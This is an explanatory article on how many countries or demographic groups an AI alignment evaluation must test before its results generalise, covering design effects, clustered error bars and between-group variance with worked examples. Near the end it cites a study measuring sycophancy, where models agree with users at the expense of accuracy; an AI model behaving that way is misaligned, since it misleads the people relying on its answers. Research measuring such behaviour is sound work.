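# How many groups must be tested before an AI result can be said to hold for new populations

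## Why more examples cannot replace more groups

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Because people differ, alignment researchers often test a model on separate populations. They might check whether a chatbot's survey answers match those of Kenyans as closely as those of Canadians, or whether a training method that helps with one age group also helps with another. Nobody can test every population, so researchers test the model on some and draw a conclusion about the rest. Statisticians worked out most of what determines how many populations are needed for a sound conclusion decades before language models existed.

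A hypothetical company wants its chatbot to answer moral and political questions the way local people would. It recruits 1,000 people in each of five countries, asks each person one question, and scores how closely the chatbot's answer matches theirs on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers call this kind of measure an alignment score. The average is 70, with a margin of error of about one point because 5,000 people took part, and the company announces that its chatbot works across cultures.

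The one-point margin is about right for a claim about only those five countries. For a claim about cultures in general, it should be four times as large. Recruiting more people in the same five countries would hardly help, because the company's sample already includes many people but very few countries.

A group is a country, culture, demographic category or user population that a study treats as one unit. An example is one scored observation inside a group, such as one person's answer or one test question. K is the number of groups and n is the number of examples in each, so the company has K = 5 and n = 1,000. An unseen group supplied no data for training or tuning the method under test. The words "across cultures" refer to a population of groups, meaning all the groups, tested or not, that the company wants its claim to cover.

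### Two kinds of variation

Scores in the example vary for two reasons. First, countries differ. Even if the company interviewed every inhabitant of every country, the chatbot would match some countries better than others. The between-group standard deviation, τ (tau), measures the spread of these true country scores. Second, people within a country differ, and the within-group standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures that spread.

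Suppose τ is 5 points and σ is 40. A σ of 40 is not strange for single answers, many of which will land near 0 or near 100. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

τ²/(τ² + σ²) = 25/(25 + 1,600) ≈ 0.015

Country accounts for 1.5% of the variance, so it hardly matters for predicting one person's score. It matters far more for an average over thousands of people, because averaging removes most of the variation between people but leaves the variation between countries unchanged.

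The algebra is short. Write one person's score as a sum:

score = μ + u + e

Here μ (mu) is the average over the whole population of groups, which is the number the company wants to know. The term u is how far this person's country is above or below μ, and e is how far this person's score is above or below the country's true score. The variance of u across countries is τ², and the variance of e within a country is σ².

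The n scores from one country all contain the same u, so averaging them leaves u unchanged. The e's differ from person to person and partly cancel, so their average has variance σ²/n. The country's observed mean therefore varies around μ with variance τ² + σ²/n.

Next, average the K country means. When the countries are independent draws from a much larger population of groups, the variance of their average is the variance of one mean divided by K:

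variance of the average = τ²/K + σ²/(Kn)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's average and μ. The number of examples per group, n, appears only in the second term. As n grows, that term goes to zero, but the first term stays at τ²/K, which only more groups can reduce.

With five countries of 1,000 people each, the first term is 25/5 = 5 and the second is 1,600/5,000 = 0.32. The standard error is the square root of 5.32, about 2.3 points, and nearly all of it comes from variation between countries. Spreading the same 5,000 interviews over fifty countries, 100 in each, leaves the second term at 0.32 but reduces the first to 25/50 = 0.5, which lowers the standard error to about 0.9 points.

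The usual formula for a simple random sample has no term for groups. It divides the total variance, 1,625, by 5,000 and gives a standard error of about 0.6 for both designs. A 95% margin of error is roughly twice the standard error, which is how the company got its one point. The right margin for five countries is at least 4.5 points, and corrections for a small K widen it further. Even if the company interviewed every inhabitant of its five countries, the standard error would still be about 2.2.

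All of this depends on τ, the spread of true scores across countries. If τ were only half a point, testing 1,000 people in each of five countries would give a standard error of about 0.6, and the simple formula would be accurate enough. But a company that has tested only five countries knows little about how much countries differ, so it can't safely assume that τ is this small.

### What 5,000 examples are worth

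The same formula, rearranged, shows how much information a study loses by taking its examples in groups. Call the total variance V and the intraclass correlation ρ (rho). Then τ² = ρV and σ² = (1 − ρ)V, and the variance of the average becomes

V/(Kn) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The term before the brackets is the variance that the simple formula gives for Kn independent examples. The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies that variance. It equals 1 when each group supplies one example, and it rises with each additional example from the same group. Dividing the total number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent examples, each from a newly drawn group, that would give the same precision.

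With 1,000 interviews in each of five countries, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.0154, or about 16.4, so the company's 5,000 interviews give about as much information as 305 independent ones. The intraclass correlation is only 1.5%, but the formula multiplies it by 999, one less than the number of interviews per country.

| Groups (K) | Examples per group (n) | Total examples | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
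|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 2.9 | 198 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.3 | 305 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 2.2 | 323 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 1.9 | 439 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 1,982 |

Fifty countries with ten people each give a larger effective sample size than five countries with ten thousand each, with a hundredth as many interviews. However large n becomes, the effective sample size can't exceed K/ρ, which is 325 for five countries in this example. The company reached 94% of that limit with its first 5,000 interviews, and the next 45,000 would raise the effective sample size by only 18.

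A standard error that is too small does the most harm when someone uses it to test a claim. Suppose the company compares a new training method with its old one, and τ and σ now describe how the gain varies between countries and between people. If the true average gain is zero, a test at the conventional 5% level should find a difference in 5% of studies. With the simple formula and 1,000 people in each of five countries, the test finds a difference in about 63% of studies.

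When the standard error is calculated correctly, a study with few groups has low power, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true average gain is 4 points, a study of five countries has a power of about 40%, and less once the test allows for the small number of groups. A study of fifty countries with the same total number of interviews has a power of about 99%.

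### How psychologists met the problem

Psychologists had the same problem with words. To test whether people process nouns and verbs differently, an experimenter shows volunteers some of each. Everybody analyses the volunteers as a sample of people. The words are also a sample, drawn from all the nouns and verbs in the language, but for a long time few researchers analysed them that way.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) compares two possible titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Almost any researcher would choose the second title, but that claim needs an analysis that allows for the chance involved in picking those particular words. The paper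 traces this concern to the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, who complained in 1964 that many studies of verbal behaviour have little scientific point if their conclusions apply only to the words used.

Herbert H. Clark named this mistake in his 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In statistics, a fixed effect covers every item the conclusion is about, while a random effect covers only a sample of them. Clark objected that psychologists analysed the words in their experiments as a fixed effect but then drew conclusions about language as a whole. The company with five countries has made the same mistake by treating those countries as fixed and then drawing conclusions about countries in general.

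The error is large enough to matter. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect and counted how often the standard tests found one. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation, people or words, raised false alarms at ten or more times the intended rate. The 63% in the chatbot example is comparable. Forster and Dickinson also found that tests that allow for both sources become very conservative when words hardly differ, so a researcher who guards against variation that isn't there will miss some real effects.

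Westfall and colleagues simulated brain-imaging experiments with different numbers of participants and stimuli (the words or pictures that participants see), assuming moderate variation between stimuli. With 16 participants and 64 stimuli, an analysis that allowed for stimulus variation gave a standardised effect (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) 17% smaller than the standard analysis did. With 64 participants and only 16 stimuli, it was 67% smaller. Participants correspond to examples here and stimuli to groups, though the match is loose because every participant saw every stimulus, whereas each person in the chatbot study lives in one country. The direction of the result still applies. When there are few stimuli, adding participants makes the standard analysis report less uncertainty and understate the true uncertainty by more. In a random sample of 100 imaging experiments, Westfall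 and colleagues judged that 63 had used several stimuli and clearly needed to generalise beyond them. They knew of no primary imaging study that had modelled both participants and stimuli as samples.

Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in 1999 that the correction is not always necessary, according to seminar slides by Schuurman (2011). They objected that experimenters seldom pick words at random, and instead match the words in one condition to those in the other or rotate words so that each appears in both conditions. Careful matching of this kind greatly reduces the bias, and in their view the ordinary test is then enough.

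An AI researcher who tests an old method and a new one in the same countries can subtract one score from the other, which removes whatever makes a country easy or hard for both methods. The relevant τ is then the spread of the gain across countries, which may well be smaller than the spread of the scores. But subtraction does not remove the variation that arises when the new method helps in some countries and hurts in others, and this is the variation that matters for a claim about unseen groups.

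Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extended the criticism well beyond words and pictures. Psychologists state their theories in ordinary language and test them with statistics, which is valid only if both refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. Yarkoni argued that much of psychology fails this condition. The company's claim fails it too, because "works across cultures" refers to observations from any culture, while the one-point margin refers only to more people from the same five countries.

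A published reply, *There is no generalizability crisis*, rejects the diagnosis, mainly on the grounds that nobody can define the full universe of ways to measure a psychological concept, so nobody can treat the measures in a study as a sample from it. This objection has little force for countries, because anyone can list them. It is stronger for "cultures" or "user populations", where two researchers may disagree about which groups belong on the list and where one group ends and the next begins. If a company can't say what its population of groups is, it has no μ to estimate, however large K is.

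### Error bars for language models

Language model tests long lacked error bars. To provide them, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen, effectively infinite population of questions, and the score as an estimate of the model's underlying skill. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the score is then the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions.

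In many tests, the questions are not independent. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to get several of its questions wrong. For such tests Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The calculation starts with the simple variance. For every pair of questions that share a passage, it multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average. It then sums these products, divides by the square of the total number of questions, and adds the result to the simple variance. If scores on the same passage rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products cancel out and the standard error is the same as in the simple formula. If the scores within each passage are perfectly correlated, each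 passage counts as a single observation.

In results from Anthropic's models, clustering raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Miller advises researchers to report the number of clusters beside the number of questions. In a study of countries, that would mean reporting the number of countries, K, beside the total number of people.

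Miller finds the same pattern one level down, where the examples are repeated answers to a single question. In a worked example with right-or-wrong scoring and questions of evenly spread difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it six times cuts it by five ninths. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions and only more questions can reduce it.

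Miller also gives a formula for power. In one illustration, a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time. If the same target were applied to people, 5,000 interviews in five countries would fall short, because interviews within a country are not independent. By the arithmetic above, they are equivalent to 305 independent ones.

Miller's clusters are sets of related questions, though, rather than populations, and the difference is clearest in the paper's one multilingual test, MGSM. It has 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, for 2,500 questions in all. Miller clusters them by problem, because a hard problem tends to be hard in every language, and this raises the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. That adjustment is right for estimating how the model would do on new problems in the same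 ten languages.

The standard error gives no guidance about an eleventh language, because each cluster contains all ten languages and the differences between them cancel out when clusters are compared. A model could score 90% in five of the languages and 60% in the other five, and the gap itself would not increase the standard error. To draw conclusions about unseen languages, an analyst would have to treat the languages as the groups, which gives K = 10 however many problems the test contains.

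Later software has kept the same focus. Chandrahas (2026) presents *evalci*, a free program that calculates these intervals from a table of results using a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and measures how much the average varies. For clustered data, it redraws whole clusters instead of single scores. The clusters Chandrahas describes are repeated answers to one question and questions about a shared passage. An analyst could enter countries as clusters instead and the calculation would still run, but with five countries it would have only five clusters to redraw.

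## Stating the claim and the groups it covers

The company's claim that its chatbot "works across cultures" can mean at least five things. Testing in five countries is plenty for one of these meanings but far too little for most of the others, so the company must specify which one it means before anyone can judge whether it tested enough.

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity a study sets out to estimate. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) applies this idea to AI tests. According to the paper, a language model test is meant to show how well the model would do on tasks similar to those in the test, but researchers commonly measure only its average on the test's own items. The same gap arises in claims about cultures, where researchers want to know how a model would do in countries similar to those tested but measure only its average across the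 tested countries.

In the table, μ and u have the same meanings as before, so a group's true score is μ + u.

| What "it works across cultures" may mean | Quantity to be estimated | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| It works on average over the tested groups | The mean of the K tested groups' true scores | "In the five countries we tested, the chatbot averages 70." |
| It works on average over a wider population of groups | μ, the mean over every group in a named population | "Averaged over all the world's countries, the chatbot scores about 70." |
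| It will work for the next group | μ + u for one group not yet tested | "In the next country we enter, the chatbot will probably score between 60 and 80." |
| It works for nearly all groups | The share of groups above a stated score | "The chatbot scores above 60 in at least nine countries out of ten." |
| It works better than a rival method | The difference between two methods in any of the quantities above | "Averaged over all countries, the new method scores 2 points higher than the old one." |

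Suppose that μ is 70 and τ is 5, that the company knows both numbers exactly, and that country scores follow a bell curve. About 95% of countries then score between 60 and 80. If τ were 10 instead, the range would be 50 to 90. The claim that the average is 70 would still be true, but the claim about the next country's score would be much less precise. Testing more countries improves the estimates of μ and τ but doesn't reduce the variation between countries.

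In practice, scores do vary between countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, with the opinions of people in many countries. The model's alignment score is about 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Scores in the low-scoring countries also vary more from question to question. An accurate average over all these countries could still mislead someone deciding whether to use the model in Egypt.

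Comparisons between methods can go wrong in the same way. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible answers during training. The ordinary method uses all of a country's preference data. Their method, SCPO, keeps only the preferences that a general-purpose reward model gets wrong, and gives less weight to the most extreme disagreements. The figures below show the percentage of cases in which each reward model favoured the answer that people from that country preferred.

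| Country | Ordinary training | SCPO before tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 60.03 | 61.11 | +1.08 |
| South Africa | 61.80 | 60.38 | −1.42 |
| New Zealand | 62.58 | 61.93 | −0.65 |
| Australia | 59.93 | 59.20 | −0.73 |
| Mexico | 60.93 | 67.65 | +6.72 |
| Israel | 65.96 | 64.32 | −1.64 |
| Canada | 63.58 | 64.45 | +0.87 |
| Average | 62.12 | 62.72 | +0.60 |

SCPO is better on average across the seven countries tested but worse in four of them. Without Mexico, it would be 0.4 points behind on average. With tuning, the average gain rises to 1.3 points and SCPO leads in five countries. Oh and colleagues also report that SCPO wins in six of the seven, but that count uses whichever variant did best in each country, so it does not describe a single method. Each country supplied training data for its own reward model, so any claim about a new country would be about repeating the whole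 procedure there with local data.

### Fixed and random groups

Clark's distinction between fixed and random effects applies to groups as well as words. The company's five countries are fixed if it sells its chatbot only there and has no plans to expand, and random if they are meant to represent other countries. In *Finite Population Correction for Two-Level Hierarchical Linear Models*, Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2018) note that researchers who compare two or three countries almost always treat them as fixed. The results of such studies generalise only to other people in the same countries.

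Treating groups as random requires assuming that they are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes new groups from those in the sample. In *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, Bryan and Jenkins explain that results extend to other countries under this assumption, which they call strong and, depending on the research, potentially unrealistic. If the company tested five rich democracies and plans to launch in a poor autocracy, it already knows that the new country differs from the sample in wealth and political system.

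Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, found five incompatible definitions of "fixed" and "random" in use. One bases the label on what interests the researcher, another on whether the sample covers the whole population, and a third on the method of estimation. Gelman's own account is easier to apply because it depends only on whether a conclusion concerns the existing groups or new ones.

Gelman gives the example of five medical treatments that doctors believe are the only ones that exist. If the doctors later learn that the five belong to a large family of treatments, their estimates for those five stay the same. But they now also use the spread among the five to estimate how much other members of the family might differ, and that estimate may be poor. Gelman points out that a researcher with plenty of data on only two groups knows a lot about those two but can say little about any others.

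### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published terms for a similar distinction in AI testing. Its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test.

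Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (physics, chemistry and biology questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary published with the study in February 2026, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond. The estimates of benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions on the test, are similar to those of generalized accuracy, which extends to similar questions. But the margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions. As a result, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could know that one model beat another on this test but have no good evidence that it would do so on a new set of similar questions.

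The simple formula, applied to question scores, gives valid margins for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. It works for generalized accuracy, which is a wide claim, because it counts questions, and a benchmark's questions are drawn from the population of interest. It failed for the chatbot study's wide claim because it counted people, while that claim is about countries.

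Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a family of regressions that separate the sources of variation. These give narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions. They also show differences that an average hides. For example, a set of models scored roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models answered any single question more consistently, but their scores varied more from one question to the next.

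The wider population in NIST's definition is a population of questions. Even for Global-MMLU Lite, generalized accuracy refers to more items like those in the test, and a good score supports no claim about a language that the test leaves out. The same distinction applies to groups, where the average over the tested groups corresponds to benchmark accuracy and μ corresponds to generalized accuracy. But a study that puts a set of questions to a set of groups has to decide separately, for questions and for groups, whether its claim extends beyond those tested. The claim may cover new questions in the same groups, the same questions in new groups, or new questions in new groups.

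### Countries are a short list that nobody drew at random

The formula τ²/K + σ²/(Kn) assumes that a study draws its groups at random from a very large population. The world has only about 200 countries, and researchers tend to test the ones they can reach, so a critic may say that the formula doesn't apply to countries.

It is easy to adjust for a short list of groups. If a study picks K groups at random from a population of N, the between-group part of the variance is multiplied by 1 − K/N, known as the finite-population correction. Lai and colleagues applied it to World Values Survey data from 51,673 participants in 38 countries, testing whether people are less satisfied with life where human rights are worse. They took the total number of countries to be 200, which gave a factor of 1 − 38/200 = 0.81. The standard error is multiplied by about the square root of that factor, 0.9, and theirs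 fell from 0.089 to 0.080.

The finite population correction barely reduces the standard error when a study tests a small share of the population. *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?* (Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues, 2020) reports that the reduction is 29% when half the population is tested, but only 2.5% when 5% is tested. The company's five countries are 2.5% of the world's, so its standard error falls only from 2.31 points to 2.28. With fifty countries of 100 people each, it would fall from 0.91 to 0.83. The correction also doesn't help with a claim about a single untested country. A company that had tested 199 of the 200 countries would know the world average almost exactly, but the last country could still be far below it.

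Since a smaller population means a smaller margin, researchers have a reason to shrink the population after seeing the results. Lai and colleagues warn against this and want the target population stated and justified before the analysis. Oh and colleagues narrowed their list in their second experiment, testing SCPO on survey questions in four of their seven countries. They left out South Africa because the survey data didn't cover it, and New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there. The average of 89.7, against 83.0 for the untrained reward model, therefore covers only four countries, which they selected partly on earlier results.

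A second reply is that the list is not short, because today's countries are themselves a sample from a superpopulation, an imaginary larger population that includes countries as they might have been or may become. Zaslavsky (2005), in *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, argues that researchers looking for a general law naturally think of the 50 US states this way, even though no other states exist. Gelman had found the finite population more meaningful for the states, but in his *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* (2005) he emphasises that one model can be used for both populations. The idea makes some practical sense for a chatbot, because opinions in every country will have changed in ten years' time and the company may want its claim to hold then too. Hirschauer and colleagues reply that nobody can judge such a claim unless the researcher says how long the supposed regularities are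 meant to last.

Others think the only honest claim is a description of the groups studied. Ballinger (2011), in *Why inferential statistics are inappropriate for development studies*, objects that if the real world is one draw from a superpopulation, nobody can find out whether that draw is typical. He would rather print the data for every country. One of his examples is a table by Shalev of union membership in 17 rich countries. Membership averages 81% where unions administer unemployment insurance and 39% elsewhere. Because the table names each country, readers can see that only four have this insurance system and that all four are small countries with fairly strong left-wing parties, facts that a regression coefficient would have hidden.

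Ballinger's argument works best when the data already cover every country. But in the company's case, some 195 countries remain untested, and anyone could run the test there and prove it wrong, so it doesn't need to appeal to imaginary worlds. However, the company lacks a random sample, and neither the finite-population correction nor the superpopulation makes up for that. Hirschauer and colleagues argue that without random selection, or an adequate correction for how the sample was selected, standard errors are meaningless and researchers should only describe their data. They do allow generalisations based on scientific argument rather than probability.

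Elliott and Valliant's *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* describes two ways to attempt a correction. An analyst can estimate how likely each unit was to enter the sample and weight the results accordingly, or build a model that predicts the results for units outside it. Both need data on what distinguishes the tested groups from the rest, and five countries provide very little data for fitting a model. The company should publish all five scores, and if it also makes a claim about other countries, it should argue openly that they resemble these five. Its calculated margin of 4.5 points or more accounts for chance in a random draw, but not for the possibility that the company picked five easy countries.

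### Counting countries or counting people

An average over groups also depends on how much each group counts. It describes the average country if the groups have equal weights, and the average person if they are weighted by population. In the results of Oh and colleagues, SCPO before tuning gains 0.6 points with equal weights and about 2.7 with rough national populations as weights. The second gain is larger because Mexico, with some 130 million people, counts for 44% of the total instead of 14%. New Zealand counts for less than 2%.

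Population weights also make the average less certain. If the weights add up to 1, the between-group part of the average's variance is τ² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1/K when K groups are weighted equally. For these seven countries, population weights make it 0.27, so a study that reports K = 7 and weights by population has only as much information about how countries differ as one with 3.7 equally weighted countries.

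The right choice depends on the claim. Population weights are of little use to a company that wants to know how its chatbot will do in the next country it enters. The company does need them to estimate how many people the chatbot serves poorly, though weights based on its expected users would be better. For demographic groups inside one country, population weights are often the natural choice. Gelman estimated voting preferences in US states by dividing adults into 3,200 categories by sex, ethnicity, age, education and state, then averaging the estimates for the 64 categories in each state in proportion to their numbers in the census.

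The weights should also match the way the study picked its groups. If a study picks countries with probability proportional to population and interviews the same number of people in each, the plain average of the country scores already describes the average person, and weighting by population again would give large countries too much weight.

### Whether a country is a culture

All of this treats the country as the unit, mostly because surveys sort people by country. Oh and colleagues did the same, but they caution that national averages can obscure the views of minorities and encourage the idea that each nation has one essential culture. A chatbot could match the majority in every country and still fail the same religious minority in all of them. Testing more countries would not reveal this unless the study scored that minority separately.

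The people sampled from a country may also not represent it. Oh and colleagues took their training data from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the answers, and used only the English data. They warn that their reward models may not suit preferences expressed in Spanish in Chile and Mexico, or in Hebrew in Israel. So the gain of 6.7 points for Mexico, which accounts for the whole average gain before tuning, comes from people in Mexico who chatted in English. The samples can also be small. The study included countries with more than 20 participants and set aside 15% of each country's participants for testing, so a country near the minimum would have had about three people in the test.

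Groups separated by a border may also not be independent. In a passage Ballinger quotes, the geographer Michael Goodchild says that administrative boundaries cut across the landscape, and that nobody can convincingly argue that two adjacent US counties are independent draws from a larger population. Australia and New Zealand share a language and much of their history, so a method that suits one will probably suit the other. If the claim is about cultures, counting them as two groups may overstate K.

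## Measuring how much results differ between groups

So far we have assumed that the chatbot company's τ, the spread of true scores between countries, is 5 points. A real company has to estimate τ from the countries it tested. The calculation is a single subtraction, but the estimate is very rough when there are few countries. The calculation also counts every lasting difference between countries as real, including differences that come from the wording of a question.

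### Removing the noise from group averages

Suppose the company's five countries average 63, 69, 70, 72 and 76. Their mean is 70. The squared distances from it add up to 90, and dividing by K − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 22.5. Observed averages vary by τ² + σ²/n, as shown earlier, so this figure overstates τ² and the second part has to come off:

estimate of τ² = variance of the group averages − σ²/n

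With σ = 40 and n = 1,000, the amount to subtract, σ²/n, is 1.6. That leaves 20.9, and τ is its square root, about 4.6 points. If the groups differ in size, the company subtracts the average of each group's σ²/n.

The subtraction matters much more in small samples. With 50 people per country, σ²/n is 32, so even five identical countries would produce averages with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Anyone who skipped the subtraction would report cultural differences that don't exist. If the five averages above had come from 50 people each, the estimate of τ² would be 22.5 − 32, which is negative. Analysts usually report zero in that case. The countries may still differ, but analysts can't tell those differences from noise.

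τ² can also be estimated without σ by splitting each group's data in half. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) did this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated everyday behaviour, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in various situations. They split each society's respondents into two halves and averaged each half. A society's true average affects both halves, but the chance errors in the two halves are unrelated, so the covariance between the halves, which measures how far they rise and fall together across societies, estimates τ². A typical average was based on only 54 ratings, and removing the chance errors reduced the measured spread between societies by roughly a tenth.

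### How little five groups reveal about τ

An estimate of spread needs an interval, just as an estimate of an average does. If the true group scores follow a bell curve and the groups are independent random draws, the interval for the standard deviation of the group averages comes from the chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The analyst multiplies the observed standard deviation by the two numbers in the table to get the ends of the interval.

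| Groups (K) | Lower multiplier | Upper multiplier | 95% interval if the estimate is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 | 3.0 to 14.4 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 | 3.4 to 9.1 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 4.0 to 6.7 |
| 90 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 4.4 to 5.9 |

The company's five averages have a standard deviation of 4.7, so the interval runs from 2.8 to 13.6. Interviewing more people in each country would not change the multipliers used to calculate this interval. Squaring each end, subtracting 1.6 and taking the square root gives an interval for τ of about 2.5 to 13.6 points. If τ were at the lower end, 95% of countries would score between 65 and 75, compared with between 43 and 97 if it were at the upper end.

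The bell-curve assumption also matters, and five groups are too few to check it. The seven-country test of the SCPO training method shows how much one unusual group can change the estimate. The gains have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the multipliers for seven groups give an interval of 1.9 to 6.4. Without Mexico, the standard deviation is 1.1, which is below that interval. If most countries barely differ and a few differ a lot, a small sample that misses the unusual ones will give an estimate of τ that is far too low, with a misleadingly narrow interval.

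### Fifty thousand respondents in thirty countries

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used far more data, from the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, in which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered questions about their values and opinions. The researchers put 47 of the questions to ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each question 20 times, took each model's most common answer, and dropped the questions that at least one model always refused to answer.

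For each question, the distance between the model's answer and the person's was divided by the number of points on the answer scale, and the result was subtracted from 1. The average over all questions is the person's alignment score. The ten models' overall averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Averaged over the models, Sweden scored highest and Bulgaria lowest, 0.09 apart. The widest gap for any demographic characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians.

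The standard deviation of the country averages ranged from 0.017 for Mistral Large to 0.032 for Claude Opus 4.6. With about 1,670 respondents per country, sampling noise makes up less than 1% of the variance, so these figures can estimate τ without correction.

Wightman and colleagues also measured the share of variation between individual scores that a regression could predict from country alone. It was 7.3% for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the rest. Treating each share as an intraclass correlation gives an effective sample size. For Claude Opus 4.6, the design effect is 1 + 1,669.5 × 0.278, or about 465. The 50,116 respondents therefore count as roughly 110 independent ones for a claim about new countries. For Mistral Large, they count as about 410.

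| | Mistral Large | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alignment score | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Between-country standard deviation | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| 95% interval for that standard deviation | 0.013 to 0.023 | 0.025 to 0.042 |
| Variance explained by country alone | 7.3% | 27.8% |
| Effective sample size for new countries | about 410 | about 110 |
| Margin of error, resampling respondents only | ±0.0005 | ±0.0005 |
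| Margin of error, treating countries as sampled | ±0.006 | ±0.012 |

Wightman and colleagues calculated the first of the two margins at the bottom by redrawing respondents at random 5,000 times, and they state that it covers only the sampling of people. That suits most of their conclusions, which concern these thirty countries and the people in them. The second margin, twice τ/√30, is 12 to 23 times as wide and applies when extending the average to other countries like these.

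The two models have nearly the same average, but Claude Opus 4.6's results vary almost twice as much from country to country. Mistral Large is clearly ahead if the margins of error count only variation among respondents. With the wider margins, the gap of 0.005 is smaller than either model's margin. Even this comparison is crude, because both models were tested on the same countries. A proper test would be based on how much the gap between the models varies from country to country.

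Adjusting for 15 demographic characteristics did little to reduce the variation between countries. Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents so that all thirty countries had roughly the same mix of these characteristics. This tested whether countries differ only because some have more graduates or more religious people, and the models agree more with some kinds of people than others. The standard deviation across countries fell only from 0.032 to 0.029 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the change was even smaller for most models.

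The choice of questions made more difference. Country alone explained far less of the variance for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium on the 21 questions about personal values, such as how important it is to be rich or to follow rules, than on the full set. The full set also covers topics such as climate policy and trust in institutions, where national politics and media may matter more. A τ estimated on one set of questions may therefore not hold for another.

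The models' inconsistency also adds uncertainty. When the researchers resampled the models' 20 answers as well as the respondents, the margin of error for DeepSeek V4's average score grew from ±0.0005 to about ±0.03. But the countries' distances from the overall average stayed stable, because a changed answer from the model tends to move every country's score.

### Variation in scores and variation in gains

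The spread of the gain, which matters when choosing between methods, can also be larger than the spread of the scores. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide the figures to calculate both. They trained four small open models to answer as each of 13 American demographic groups would, then checked whether this also changed the models' sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

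The most effective method tested was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Here the favoured answer was the group's most common response to a survey question. The table gives the percentage of about 265 new questions on which the model's preferred answer matched the group's most common one, averaged over the four models.

| Group | Before training | After DPO | Gain |
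|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5 | 53.4 | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9 | 41.7 | 6.8 |
| Men | 40.8 | 43.6 | 2.8 |
| Women | 39.0 | 48.2 | 9.2 |
| High school or less | 39.1 | 45.5 | 6.4 |
| Some college | 41.2 | 48.4 | 7.3 |
| College degree | 40.1 | 47.8 | 7.7 |
| Low income | 40.5 | 49.4 | 8.9 |
| Middle income | 40.6 | 47.4 | 6.8 |
| High income | 39.8 | 46.2 | 6.5 |
| Married or partnered | 40.0 | 44.9 | 4.9 |
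| Previously married | 40.0 | 46.4 | 6.4 |
| Never married | 40.3 | 49.1 | 8.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Before training, all the groups except Republicans have similar scores. Every group improves with training, but the gains vary more than the starting scores did, and the starting scores hardly predict the gains. Men start nearly two points ahead of women and finish almost five points behind. Someone who had measured only the spread of scores before training would have expected the method to work about equally well for every group.

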